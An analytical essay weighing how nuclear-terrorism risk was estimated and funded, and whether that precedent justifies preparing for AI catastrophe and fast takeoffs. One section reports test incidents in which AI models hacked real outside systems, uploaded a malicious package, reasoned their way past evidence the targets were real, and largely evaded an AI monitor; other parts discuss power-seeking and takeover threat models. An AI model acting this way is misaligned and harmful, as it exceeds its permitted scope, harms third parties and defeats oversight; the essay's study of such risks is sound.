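In the third row, 1 − 0.056 is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power of 0.6 gives the chance that a year passes without an explosion, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one. The fourth row does the same for ten years. Its result matches the average in Lugar's survey, which Bunn says is a coincidence.

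Bunn presents these inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. He counts three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years. If there were no others, each group's yearly chance of making an attempt would be 10–20%, and the ten-year probability of an explosion would be 11–21%. He used 30% for the yearly chance to allow for undetected attempts.

He also answers sceptics. Even if the chance of an attack is only 1% over ten years, the expected loss is $40 billion, or $4 billion a year. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth up to $400 million a year by the break-even formula.

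The model is more useful for comparing policies. In one of Bunn's examples, better security at nuclear sites halves the success rate of two kinds of attempt, cuts that of a third by 40%, and leads terrorists to try 20% less often. The ten-year probability falls from 29% to 14%, which would be worth about $600 billion. In another example, counterterrorism eliminates 20% of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. Bunn reports that this lowers the probability to 9.4%, but his inputs give about 15%, so the two policies are about equally effective in his model.

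### Is a number meaningful at all?

Downes and Hobbs think none of these numbers means much. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", one with so little relevant data that nobody can meaningfully give it a probability. Their other example is an invasion by hostile aliens. Even a forecaster with good judgment and training in statistics would do no better, because the necessary knowledge about the event is missing.

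They also object to models made of a chain of steps. Engineers developed these models for machines such as nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike machine parts, change their behaviour in response to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and about as many people died overall. Bunn has to assume a probability that terrorists will try, whereas a good model would derive it from their goals and the obstacles they face. He acknowledges that terrorists may respond to better security by improving their own abilities, but his model doesn't include this.

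The criticism of the models is fair, but the comparison with aliens is not, because we have more evidence about nuclear terrorism. At least two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried to get nuclear weapons and failed. That is still too little evidence to choose between estimates of 5% and 30% per decade.

Congress asked for an official study of the problem in its defence legislation for 2020. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reached three main conclusions:

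- Past cases are so rare that they offer little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism.
- The possible scenarios are numerous and depend on one another, and assessing them often depends on the values, perceptions and intentions of many people.
- Different methods of risk analysis suit different situations and goals.

The National Academies committee said it was unclear whether an estimate of the overall risk would be useful for policy. It was more hopeful about narrower questions, such as which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit, how reliably a detector at a border crossing works, or how much each of several investments would reduce the risk. Officials can often answer these without knowing the overall probability, but they need at least a rough idea of it to decide how much to spend in total on countering nuclear terrorism rather than on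 floods or cancer.

### Securing material abroad

Governments had begun to prepare long before anyone published these estimates. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 22,000 of its smaller nuclear weapons were spread across fourteen republics. Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for a programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar, that helped Russia and its neighbours return weapons to Russia, dismantle them and guard the rest. The Pentagon's share of the work typically cost about $400 million a year.

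According to Allison, nobody had found a loose weapon twenty-five years later. Either the programme worked very well or Cheney's worry was exaggerated, and it is hard to tell which.

Later programmes dealt mainly with weapons-usable material. President Barack Obama held four summits between 2010 and 2016, where leaders of more than fifty countries had to report what they had done. Allison counts 52 countries with such material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 by 2016. Governments also shut down or converted more than fifty civilian research reactors that had used it. Ukraine gave up the last of its stock in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and fighting broke out in the country's east. Nobody had predicted the fighting, so removing the material turned out to be more valuable than it had seemed.

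These achievements are easy to count, but they don't measure how much the risk fell. Bunn points out that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than a site with enough for ten, because terrorists would go to whichever site had the weakest security. Removing material from a well-guarded laboratory might reduce the number of countries that hold it but hardly affect the risk.

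Money doesn't guarantee good security. The United States had some of the strictest nuclear security rules in the world in 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached a building full of weapons material at a site in Tennessee. They had time to sing peace songs before a single guard stopped them. The National Academies committee partly blames managers who had tried to save money on a new alarm system, which produced about ten times as many false alarms as before.

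Some of these preparations have lasted better than others. The countries that gave up their material no longer have any for terrorists to steal, and an agreement among more than a hundred countries to protect nuclear material has been legally binding since 2016. But the summits ended that year. The United States and Russia, which hold about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, stopped most of their joint security work after 2014, and by 2022 nearly all contact between their nuclear scientists had ended. The United States also abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Allison had listed as a main reason to think the risk had fallen.

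### Detectors and emergency plans

The United States also tried to stop nuclear material at its borders. Allison reports that it installed 1,300 radiation detectors at ports after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Bunn supports detectors at important crossings but expects little from them. He compares relying on the border to defending only at the goal line in football, when the line is thousands of kilometres long and mostly unguarded. Material is much easier to protect while its owners still know where it is.

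Federal auditors especially criticized a plan to replace the detectors with more advanced ones. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, found that the cost-benefit analysis assumed the new machines would perform better than they had in tests. The Department of Homeland Security eventually cancelled the project after spending more than $200 million.

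The US government also prepared for the aftermath of an attack. In the mid-2000s the White House's Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security produced fifteen National Planning Scenarios for emergency planners. The first describes a nuclear explosion in a large city. Twelve of the fifteen are deliberate attacks, and the others are a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Each scenario includes estimates of casualties, damage and recovery time but not of probability, so a city could work out how many hospital beds it would need without estimating how likely the event was.

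This is the closest that governments came to planning from possibility alone. It is a reasonable way to find out what a disaster would require, but it doesn't show how many beds a city should buy. Both sides of the debate accept some spending of this kind. Bunn wants hospitals to be able to treat a sudden rush of burn victims. Mueller thinks inexpensive exercises may be worthwhile and protective measures are easier to justify if they also help in an earthquake or hurricane. He would also teach the public more about radiation, because people who overestimate its dangers may panic, and studies of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster found that fear and relocation damaged health more than the radiation.

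US agencies still don't share a single estimate of the risk. The National Academies' follow-up study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), lists the methods that offices described to the committee. Most offices use intelligence assessments, rankings of materials and sites, exercises or expert judgment. Only two entries mention calculating probabilities as Bunn did. Analysts most often focus on whether terrorists could get material, which they can study directly.

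### The one percent doctrine

Late in 2001 a CIA analyst told Vice President Cheney that al-Qaeda probably didn't have a nuclear weapon, but that he couldn't be sure. According to Mueller, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance, the government had to pursue it "as if it were true". This was the origin of the one percent doctrine.

If the doctrine means that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack deserves a thorough investigation, hardly anyone would disagree. Mueller himself says that a real 1% chance would be very serious. But if it means that the government should act as if the attack were certain, it exaggerates the expected loss a hundredfold. At Bunn's figure of $4 trillion, a 1% chance of an attack is an expected loss of $40 billion, but a government that treated the attack as certain might spend up to $4 trillion to prevent it.

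The second reading was part of the case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President Bush said that hostile states were clearly the most likely sources of such weapons for terrorists. Bunn argues that this belief was fundamental to the rationale for the war, and the National Academies committee says that one of the main public arguments for it was the fear that Iraq might be helping terrorists. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. The war cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars and killed a very large number of people.

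Bunn reports that before the Iraq war, US intelligence agencies unanimously thought Iraq was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States. They made exceptions for cases where military operations might be about to bring down Saddam Hussein's government, or where he might want revenge for them. The invasion was supposed to prevent such an attack, but it made these exceptions more likely to apply. A planner who asked only whether Iraq could arm terrorists would have missed this, because the answer was the same with or without a war.

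The war also had other motives, and nobody can say how much the one percent doctrine contributed. Some people who thought nuclear terrorism was likely drew different conclusions. Bunn estimated a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over a decade, but he thought that states were very unlikely to give terrorists a bomb and that the money would do more good securing badly guarded sites. His policy was much cheaper than the war, even though his estimate was far higher than 1%.

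### What was worth the money?

Mueller has also tested the spending against a break-even calculation. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), he and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the 2001 attacks. They assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk from terrorism, and that a typical attack, such as a car bomb in a crowded square, would cost $100 million. The spending would then be worthwhile only if terrorists would otherwise carry out

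$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667

successful attacks every year, or more than four a day.

Few people would guess that car bombs were so common, but the result changes if nuclear terrorism is included. With Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for a nuclear attack, the same $75 billion would break even at a yearly probability of about 4.2%, not far above his estimate of 3.4%. This generously assumes that airport security and the rest of the $75 billion removed 45% of the nuclear risk, so the spending probably fails the test even with his numbers. Still, Bunn's estimate puts the spending close to break-even, whereas at 1% per decade the same reduction would be worth only about $1.8 billion a year.

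The case for low-cost measures depends much less on whether Mueller or Allison is right about the risk. Mueller calls Nunn-Lugar "generally desirable" and rather inexpensive, and he also wants better inventories of nuclear material. Allison says it hardly matters whether the odds are 51% or 15%, because the consequences would be devastating and the cost of reducing the risk is modest. They therefore support much of the same programme, though they disagree about almost everything else.

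Probability still mattered despite this agreement. If an attempt really had only one chance in 3.5 billion and terrorists made six attempts in a decade, the expected loss from a $4 trillion attack would be less than $7,000 per decade, far too little to justify Nunn-Lugar. So if Mueller supports the programme as a defence against terrorists, he must think the risk is much higher than he calculated. At $400 million a year, a programme that halved the risk would break even if the probability of an attack were about 0.2% per decade, and most published estimates are far higher.

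### What twenty quiet years show

As of late 2026, terrorists haven't exploded a nuclear bomb, which is stronger evidence against some of the high estimates than others. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or anyone else, at 20% a year. The table compares his figure with the others, with each risk held constant and six attempts per decade counted for Mueller.

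| Estimate | Chance of an attack in ten years | Chance of twenty years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 2007 | 89% | 1% |
| Allison, 2004 (at 51%) | 51% | 24% |
| Bunn's example, 2006 | 29% | 50% |
| Median expert in Lugar's survey, 2005 | 20% | 64% |
| Bunn's figure for sceptics | 1% | 98% |
| Mueller's twenty hurdles | About one in 580 million | Almost 100% |

Twenty years without a nuclear terrorist attack are strong evidence against Garwin's estimate but only weak evidence against Bunn's. If Bunn's figure of 29% per decade was right, the chance of twenty years without an attack was about 50%, and it would be about twice that if the risk was 1% per decade. Someone who thought in 2006 that these two figures were equally likely to be right would have had an overall estimate of 15% per decade, and after twenty years without an attack they should lower it to about 10.5%. The lack of attacks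 is even weaker evidence about whether the risk is 1% or one in 580 million, since twenty years without an attack would be nearly certain under either figure.

The survey's average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within five years was 16.4%, so most of the experts would have expected five years without one. Yet after four years without an attack, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

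Allison makes the opposite mistake. He compares his forecast to a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and says we learn very little from one toss landing tails. He is right that a decade without an attack doesn't refute his forecast, but such a decade was about twice as likely if the sceptics were right, so he should have become somewhat less confident. Instead, he put the chance of an attack in the next ten years at 51% or more, arguing that new dangers such as North Korea's growing arsenal had cancelled out the progress. That decade ended in 2024, also without an attack. He admits that he may have "slipped from analysis to advocacy".

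The preparations make the record even harder to interpret. Allison's forecast was conditional on governments doing little more than they were in 2004, and they did a lot more. If better security cut Bunn's ten-year probability from 29% to 14% at the start, the chance of twenty years without an attack rises from 50% to 74%. So the absence of an attack could mean that the danger was always small, that the programmes worked, or that the world was lucky. Mueller complains that such forecasts are almost impossible to refute, because if no attack happens, the forecaster can say that governments changed course.

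The earlier steps are a better test because they should happen more often than explosions. Bunn's inputs imply about twelve serious attempts in twenty years, each with a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one. The chance that all twelve would fail at this stage is only about 7%. No such success is publicly known. If there were none, that is much stronger evidence than the lack of explosions that his inputs were too high or that preparations lowered the actual rates. But terrorists and governments both have reasons to keep attempts secret, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can be sure how many there were.

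## Does the comparison with nuclear terrorism hold for AI?

People who compare AI with nuclear terrorism usually want to show that large preparations would have a precedent. They argue that if governments prepare for an attack that has never happened and whose odds experts dispute, they can't refuse to prepare for an AI catastrophe on the same grounds.

The comparison appeals to consistency, since a government should treat similar risks similarly. But it could do that by spending less on nuclear terrorism instead of more on AI. The precedent supports spending on AI only if the nuclear spending was wise, and the record is mixed. Securing poorly guarded uranium was probably good value, the cancelled radiation detectors were a waste, and the invasion of Iraq did great harm.

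The answer also depends on the AI scenario. Terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon are quite similar to terrorists who build a nuclear bomb, but a company that loses control of its own AI is much less similar.

### The case for borrowing nuclear policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for applying nuclear policy to AI. It proposes that rival states deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends that countries compete harder, for example by making their own AI chips.

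The closest AI parallel to preventing nuclear terrorism is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences for every sale, inspections, and chips that report their location. Companies would protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and block malicious users. One of their examples is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise but made enough sarin to kill 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a similar group with AI guidance could do far more damage.

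Hendrycks and colleagues think that loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI take over AI research at full speed, so they don't rely on bare possibility. They also want developers to keep the risk near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set in 1945, when some scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, is 400 times Compton's limit. But Compton's limit is a rule for deciding whether to run a test, and a government can't use it to work out how much to spend on defence.

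*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that many of the lessons don't depend on the two technologies being very alike. For example, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. Toby Ord concludes that a leading AI project couldn't keep its ideas secret for long, so it shouldn't leave safety work until just before it builds powerful AI. That is a good reason to prepare early whether or not AI resembles a bomb, but the argument from consistency depends on a much closer resemblance.

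### How well people understand the danger

Terrorists have never detonated a nuclear bomb, but we know what one would do to a city because nuclear bombs destroyed two cities in 1945. Experts disagree about whether terrorists could get a bomb.

Experts also disagree about how loss of control would happen. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals might seek power at people's expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes many ways to resist this argument, such as doubting that anyone can build a powerful enough system by 2070. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call loss of control the least understood of the threats they discuss.

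This makes it harder to justify a large AI programme by pointing to the nuclear one. Officials who put a better lock on a uranium store know roughly how it helps, whereas governments often fund AI safety work to find out what would help. However, this uncertainty is also a good reason to fund the research.

### Whether there is something to guard

Terrorists can't build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and they would find it extremely hard to make either. A government that locks up the existing stocks therefore blocks nearly every route to a bomb.

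Hendrycks and colleagues think chips can play the same role, because very few companies can make the best ones and a model's performance on standard tests correlates closely with the computing power used to train it. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, disagree. They point to reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China. They also expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually and better algorithms to get more out of each chip.

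Copying is an even bigger problem for the comparison. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Training a model takes a huge number of chips, but running it takes far fewer. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also contrasts the rare materials that fission requires with models that spread cheaply once someone releases their weights. Chip controls could still delay terrorists who want to train a dangerous model, but would do much less to stop terrorists who download one.

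### Whether the danger is an adversary or a product

Governments that prepare for nuclear terrorism are defending against someone else, but if a company loses control of its AI, the danger comes from the company's own product. Shulman and Armstrong pointed this out in an early comparison of the nuclear and AI arms races. A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly when someone uses it, but an AI capable of starting an intelligence explosion could cause a disaster while its makers are still developing it.

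Like a terrorist, an AI that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Planners would therefore face the problem that Downes and Hobbs raised about terrorists, who change their behaviour in response to defences.

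Governments had no way to stop al-Qaeda from existing, but they could in principle stop a company from building a dangerous AI. Stopping one is difficult because the winner of a race to build it would get much of the benefit, while everyone would share the risk. Shulman and Armstrong add that the developers who are most optimistic or careless about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead. Nuclear terrorism has no similar problem, because the owners of uranium had nothing to gain from letting terrorists have it.

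### What restriction would cost

Restricting bomb material deprives the public of very little, and hardly anyone noticed when research reactors stopped using it. But restrictions on AI could delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Horowitz and Kahn emphasize that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI policy on bodies that set standards for widely used products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This seems sensible for most uses of AI. The approach is less clearly adequate for an AI that its makers can't control, because safety standards usually improve after accidents, and a large enough accident might leave no chance to improve them. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be different, but in June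 2025 they considered it too ambiguous and unproven to plan around. Forecast timelines have since become much shorter, which makes that position harder to defend.

The downsides of restriction count against a pause or a ban on publishing models, but they barely weaken the case for safety research, protection against theft or better disease surveillance, the AI measures most similar to guarding uranium.

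### How bad the worst case is

The comparison understates the case for preparing for AI in one respect, which is the size of the potential loss. At $10 million per life, the death of every American would be a loss about 800 times Bunn's figure for a terrorist nuclear attack. A programme that cost $400 million a year, like Nunn-Lugar, and halved the risk of extinction would therefore break even if that risk were about one in 400,000 per decade, compared with one in 500 (0.2%) for nuclear terrorism. But it is much harder to believe that $400 million a year would halve the risk from AI.

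Extinction is also much harder to bring about than a nuclear explosion. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and two colleagues investigated whether AI could kill everyone. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to rebuild the population. But the team couldn't rule out extinction through a combination of engineered diseases, or through the secret manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

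In all of the team's scenarios, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction couldn't happen by accident. This is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than smaller disasters, but a government would also want to prevent an AI from killing a billion people.

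### Whether smaller incidents give warning

Known attempts at nuclear terrorism are rare, so there are few public warnings, but AI companies have already had several incidents to study. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that during testing some of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into systems at three organisations.

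In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth it had found later. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions told it it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

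In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the systems were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the test from earlier points.

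In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, finding that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

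These findings raise a worry about relying on tests to catch dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted it, and one of its monitoring systems, itself an AI model, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation, and about half when Anthropic removed those claims. Configuring the tests better wouldn't have been enough either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

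But the incidents are weak evidence that AI will try to take power. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. It was judging its own products, so the independent investigation it has commissioned from METR will be better evidence on this point. We also can't infer from the incidents how often models would do this in ordinary use, since all four models were told to hack something.

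Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots", and they have been useful. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by leaving out exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had left them out partly because its employees found the version without them more usable. A company can learn this much only if it survives the first failures. The incidents make it more plausible that small accidents will come before large ones, but they don't show that every kind of catastrophe would come with such a warning.

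### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith estimates the risk from power-seeking AI by dividing it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of those steps, much as Bunn and Mueller did for nuclear terrorism. Each probability in the table is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
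| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Bunn's model allows for repeated attempts, whereas Carlsmith's estimate already covers every AI system built before 2070. Bunn could also compare some of his inputs with known attempts, while the AI systems Carlsmith modeled didn't exist when he wrote.

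As with Mueller's hurdles, multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give a badly wrong answer if the steps depend on one another. Suppose a catastrophe takes six steps, each with a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the overall chance is 4.7%. Now suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, every step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, every step has a 30% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance on its own, but the overall chance is about 27%.

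Carlsmith avoids this error in principle by making each probability conditional, but that is hard in practice. Someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and decide whether the damage shows that people are bad at controlling AI or would finally make them act. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore tells assessors to consider how the steps affect one another and how many chances each one has to occur. The Mythos 5 incident is a small example of steps affecting one another, because the faulty reasoning that led the model to continue would also have misled the monitor.

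Omitted paths are another source of error. Carlsmith's figure covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves out terrorists who use AI to make a disease. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people might lose control gradually and permanently, and that leaving this out of a model amounts to assuming its probability is zero.

The philosopher Leonard Dung concludes that multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe gives a lower bound on the total risk. Other philosophers instead list the ways humanity might survive, such as a halt in AI progress or success at alignment, and multiply the chances that each one fails. This tends to overestimate the risk, because people may overlook ways to survive, such as several powerful AIs preventing one another from taking over. Dung suggests using the two methods together, as a lower and an upper bound. This is a good check on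 missing scenarios, but the results are true bounds only if the probabilities used are right.

Averages can also mislead. Bates's 2022 contest essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, became known for estimating the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's model. A computer then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, but about one in 20 was 50% or more.

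The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no later answer can raise it. The 1.6% is the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the results together and taking a root, so very low results pull it down sharply. The ordinary average was around 15%. In the six-step example above, the two possible risks are 53% and 0.07%. Their geometric mean is 2%, but someone who doesn't know which applies faces a 27% chance of catastrophe. A government calculating expected loss should therefore use the ordinary average, which in Bates's case is about nine times the 1.6% figure.

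Bates acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are correlated, and that it assumes only one dangerous system is ever built. The survey is also too old to be a good guide to the current risk. Its more lasting result is that most of the risk came from a minority of bad cases, just as a few capable groups could account for most of the risk of nuclear terrorism. Bates recommended spending more to find out whether we are in one of those cases, and thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

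## Does preparing for a fast takeoff also cover a slow one?

The fourth premise of the argument for preparing is that the effort isn't wasted if events go slowly. Its supporters usually have AI takeoff in mind. If a takeoff lasts three months, nobody will have time to pass laws or invent safety methods once it begins, whereas people can do much of this work during a takeoff that lasts twenty years. So a government that prepares for a fast takeoff seems to lose very little, because if takeoff is slow, it will only have done the work early.

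The part of the claim about fast takeoffs is hard to dispute. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which argues for OpenAI's strategy, adds that people couldn't coordinate once the danger was clearer. The part about slow takeoffs is more doubtful, and people hold strong and weak versions of it.

The strong version of the claim is that preparing for a fast takeoff is at least as useful as preparing for a slow one, whichever happens. If this were true, a government could choose between the two without knowing how likely a fast takeoff is. The weak version is that preparing for a fast takeoff costs so little that a government should do it as insurance, even if it may not be the best preparation for a slow one.

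### Who will do the work, and when

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord give a good reason to concentrate on fast takeoffs: a slow one would attract far more safety work. Researchers don't yet know what form human-level AI will take, so some of their current work will turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff they could study the actual systems, which might make their work several times more valuable. The public might also become as worried about AI as it is about climate change, and the total amount of work could become hundreds of times larger. A fast takeoff would end before any of this happened, so people would have to rely mostly on what they had done beforehand.

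One more researcher therefore makes a bigger difference in a fast takeoff. Suppose each doubling of total research lowers the risk by the same amount, and a slow takeoff would attract 200 times as much research as a fast one. An extra year of someone's work is then worth 200 times as much in a fast takeoff. Research that helps only in a fast takeoff is then a better choice than research that helps only in a slow one if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 1/201, or about 0.5%.

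A slow takeoff would produce so much other research that today's would hardly matter. This is a strong argument for giving priority to research for a fast takeoff, but it counts against the claim that such research also covers a slow one.

The 0.5% figure also assumes that the later researchers would work on the right problems. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, but they may train their systems in ways that hide the rest. Some research also takes years no matter how many people work on it. So early work could still be valuable in a slow takeoff if it dealt with problems that companies would otherwise neglect, though it might differ from the work people would do for a fast one.

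Cotton-Barratt and Ord think safety researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but that governments and others choosing an overall strategy should not, because the strategy may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, so anyone who took a fast takeoff for granted would oppose it. But an AI that is hard to understand might also have trouble improving itself. That would make a fast takeoff less likely, so they suggest that people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI. They also worry that warnings about self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

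### The cost of being early

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, 2017), the economist Robin Hanson thinks the main reason for society to work on AI risk now is the possibility of a "foom", a fast takeoff in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Without a foom, he expects law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain AI systems much as they restrain companies and governments. He concludes that work on AI risk now may be worth much less if a foom is unlikely.

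A foom is a narrower scenario than a fast takeoff because it also requires a single team to get ahead of the rest of the world. If every leading company's AI became vastly more capable in the same few months, the takeoff would be fast but would not be a foom. Courts and elections might still be too slow to keep up, so someone who doubts that a foom will happen can still have reason to prepare for a fast takeoff.

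Hanson's point about cost applies more widely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that people will know more about the problem later, and that resources spent now have other uses. For example, $10 billion invested at 5% a year above inflation grows to about $26.5 billion in twenty years. A government that does a job twenty years early therefore gives up more than half of what the money could have bought, and acts with less information.

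Early work can also go out of date. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that in a slow takeoff, AI would transform the economy and society well before it became superhuman, so earlier work on policy and institutions might be irrelevant by then. For example, an agreement among today's leading AI companies would be of little use if other companies had replaced them.

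In their Forethought paper, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that some work should wait. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But they give several reasons why people can't leave everything to later AI:

- Some dangers may come before the AI that could deal with them. A group might seize a country using moderately capable AI, and would then control the better AI that followed.
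- Countries are setting rules now, on autonomous weapons for example, that could last into an intelligence explosion.
- It takes years to negotiate treaties, train officials and replace leaders.
- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

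These are good reasons to do particular things early, and most of them apply to takeoffs lasting a few years as well as to very fast ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that much of this preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. Their example is the "if-then commitment", a promise to take a safety measure if a test finds a specified danger. Until a test finds one, the only expense is designing and running the tests. This supports the weak version of the claim, but only for measures that people can put in place quickly. Suppose a company promises to protect its AI against foreign spies once the AI reaches a certain level of capability, and the protections take two years to build. In a three-month takeoff, they would be finished too late. The company would have to build them in advance, which is no longer cheap.

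### Which preparations carry over

Emergency powers designed for a fast takeoff are poorly suited to a slow one. Legislatures can take a year or more to pass a law, so a government that wanted to stop a three-month takeoff would need the power to shut down data centres before the takeoff began. In a slow takeoff it could pass ordinary laws instead, and officials would have years to misuse the emergency power. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that such powers tend to escalate because each new technology raises the same questions. They are discussing the misuse of AI, but the same problem would arise in a slow takeoff.

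One of their examples is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door into private communications and began a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the case also shows that a government can lift a bad restriction, so the harm needn't be permanent.

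Emergency powers would be safer if only a narrow trigger could activate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. But a slow takeoff could also pass that point, so a trigger meant only for fast takeoffs would have to measure speed, for example three years' worth of progress in six months.

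Protecting model weights against theft carries over better to a slow takeoff. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best AI. In a three-month takeoff, a lead of that size could be decisive. In a ten-year takeoff, rivals would catch up repeatedly even without stealing anything, so protection would matter less. It would still keep the newest models from terrorists for a while and give defenders time to prepare.

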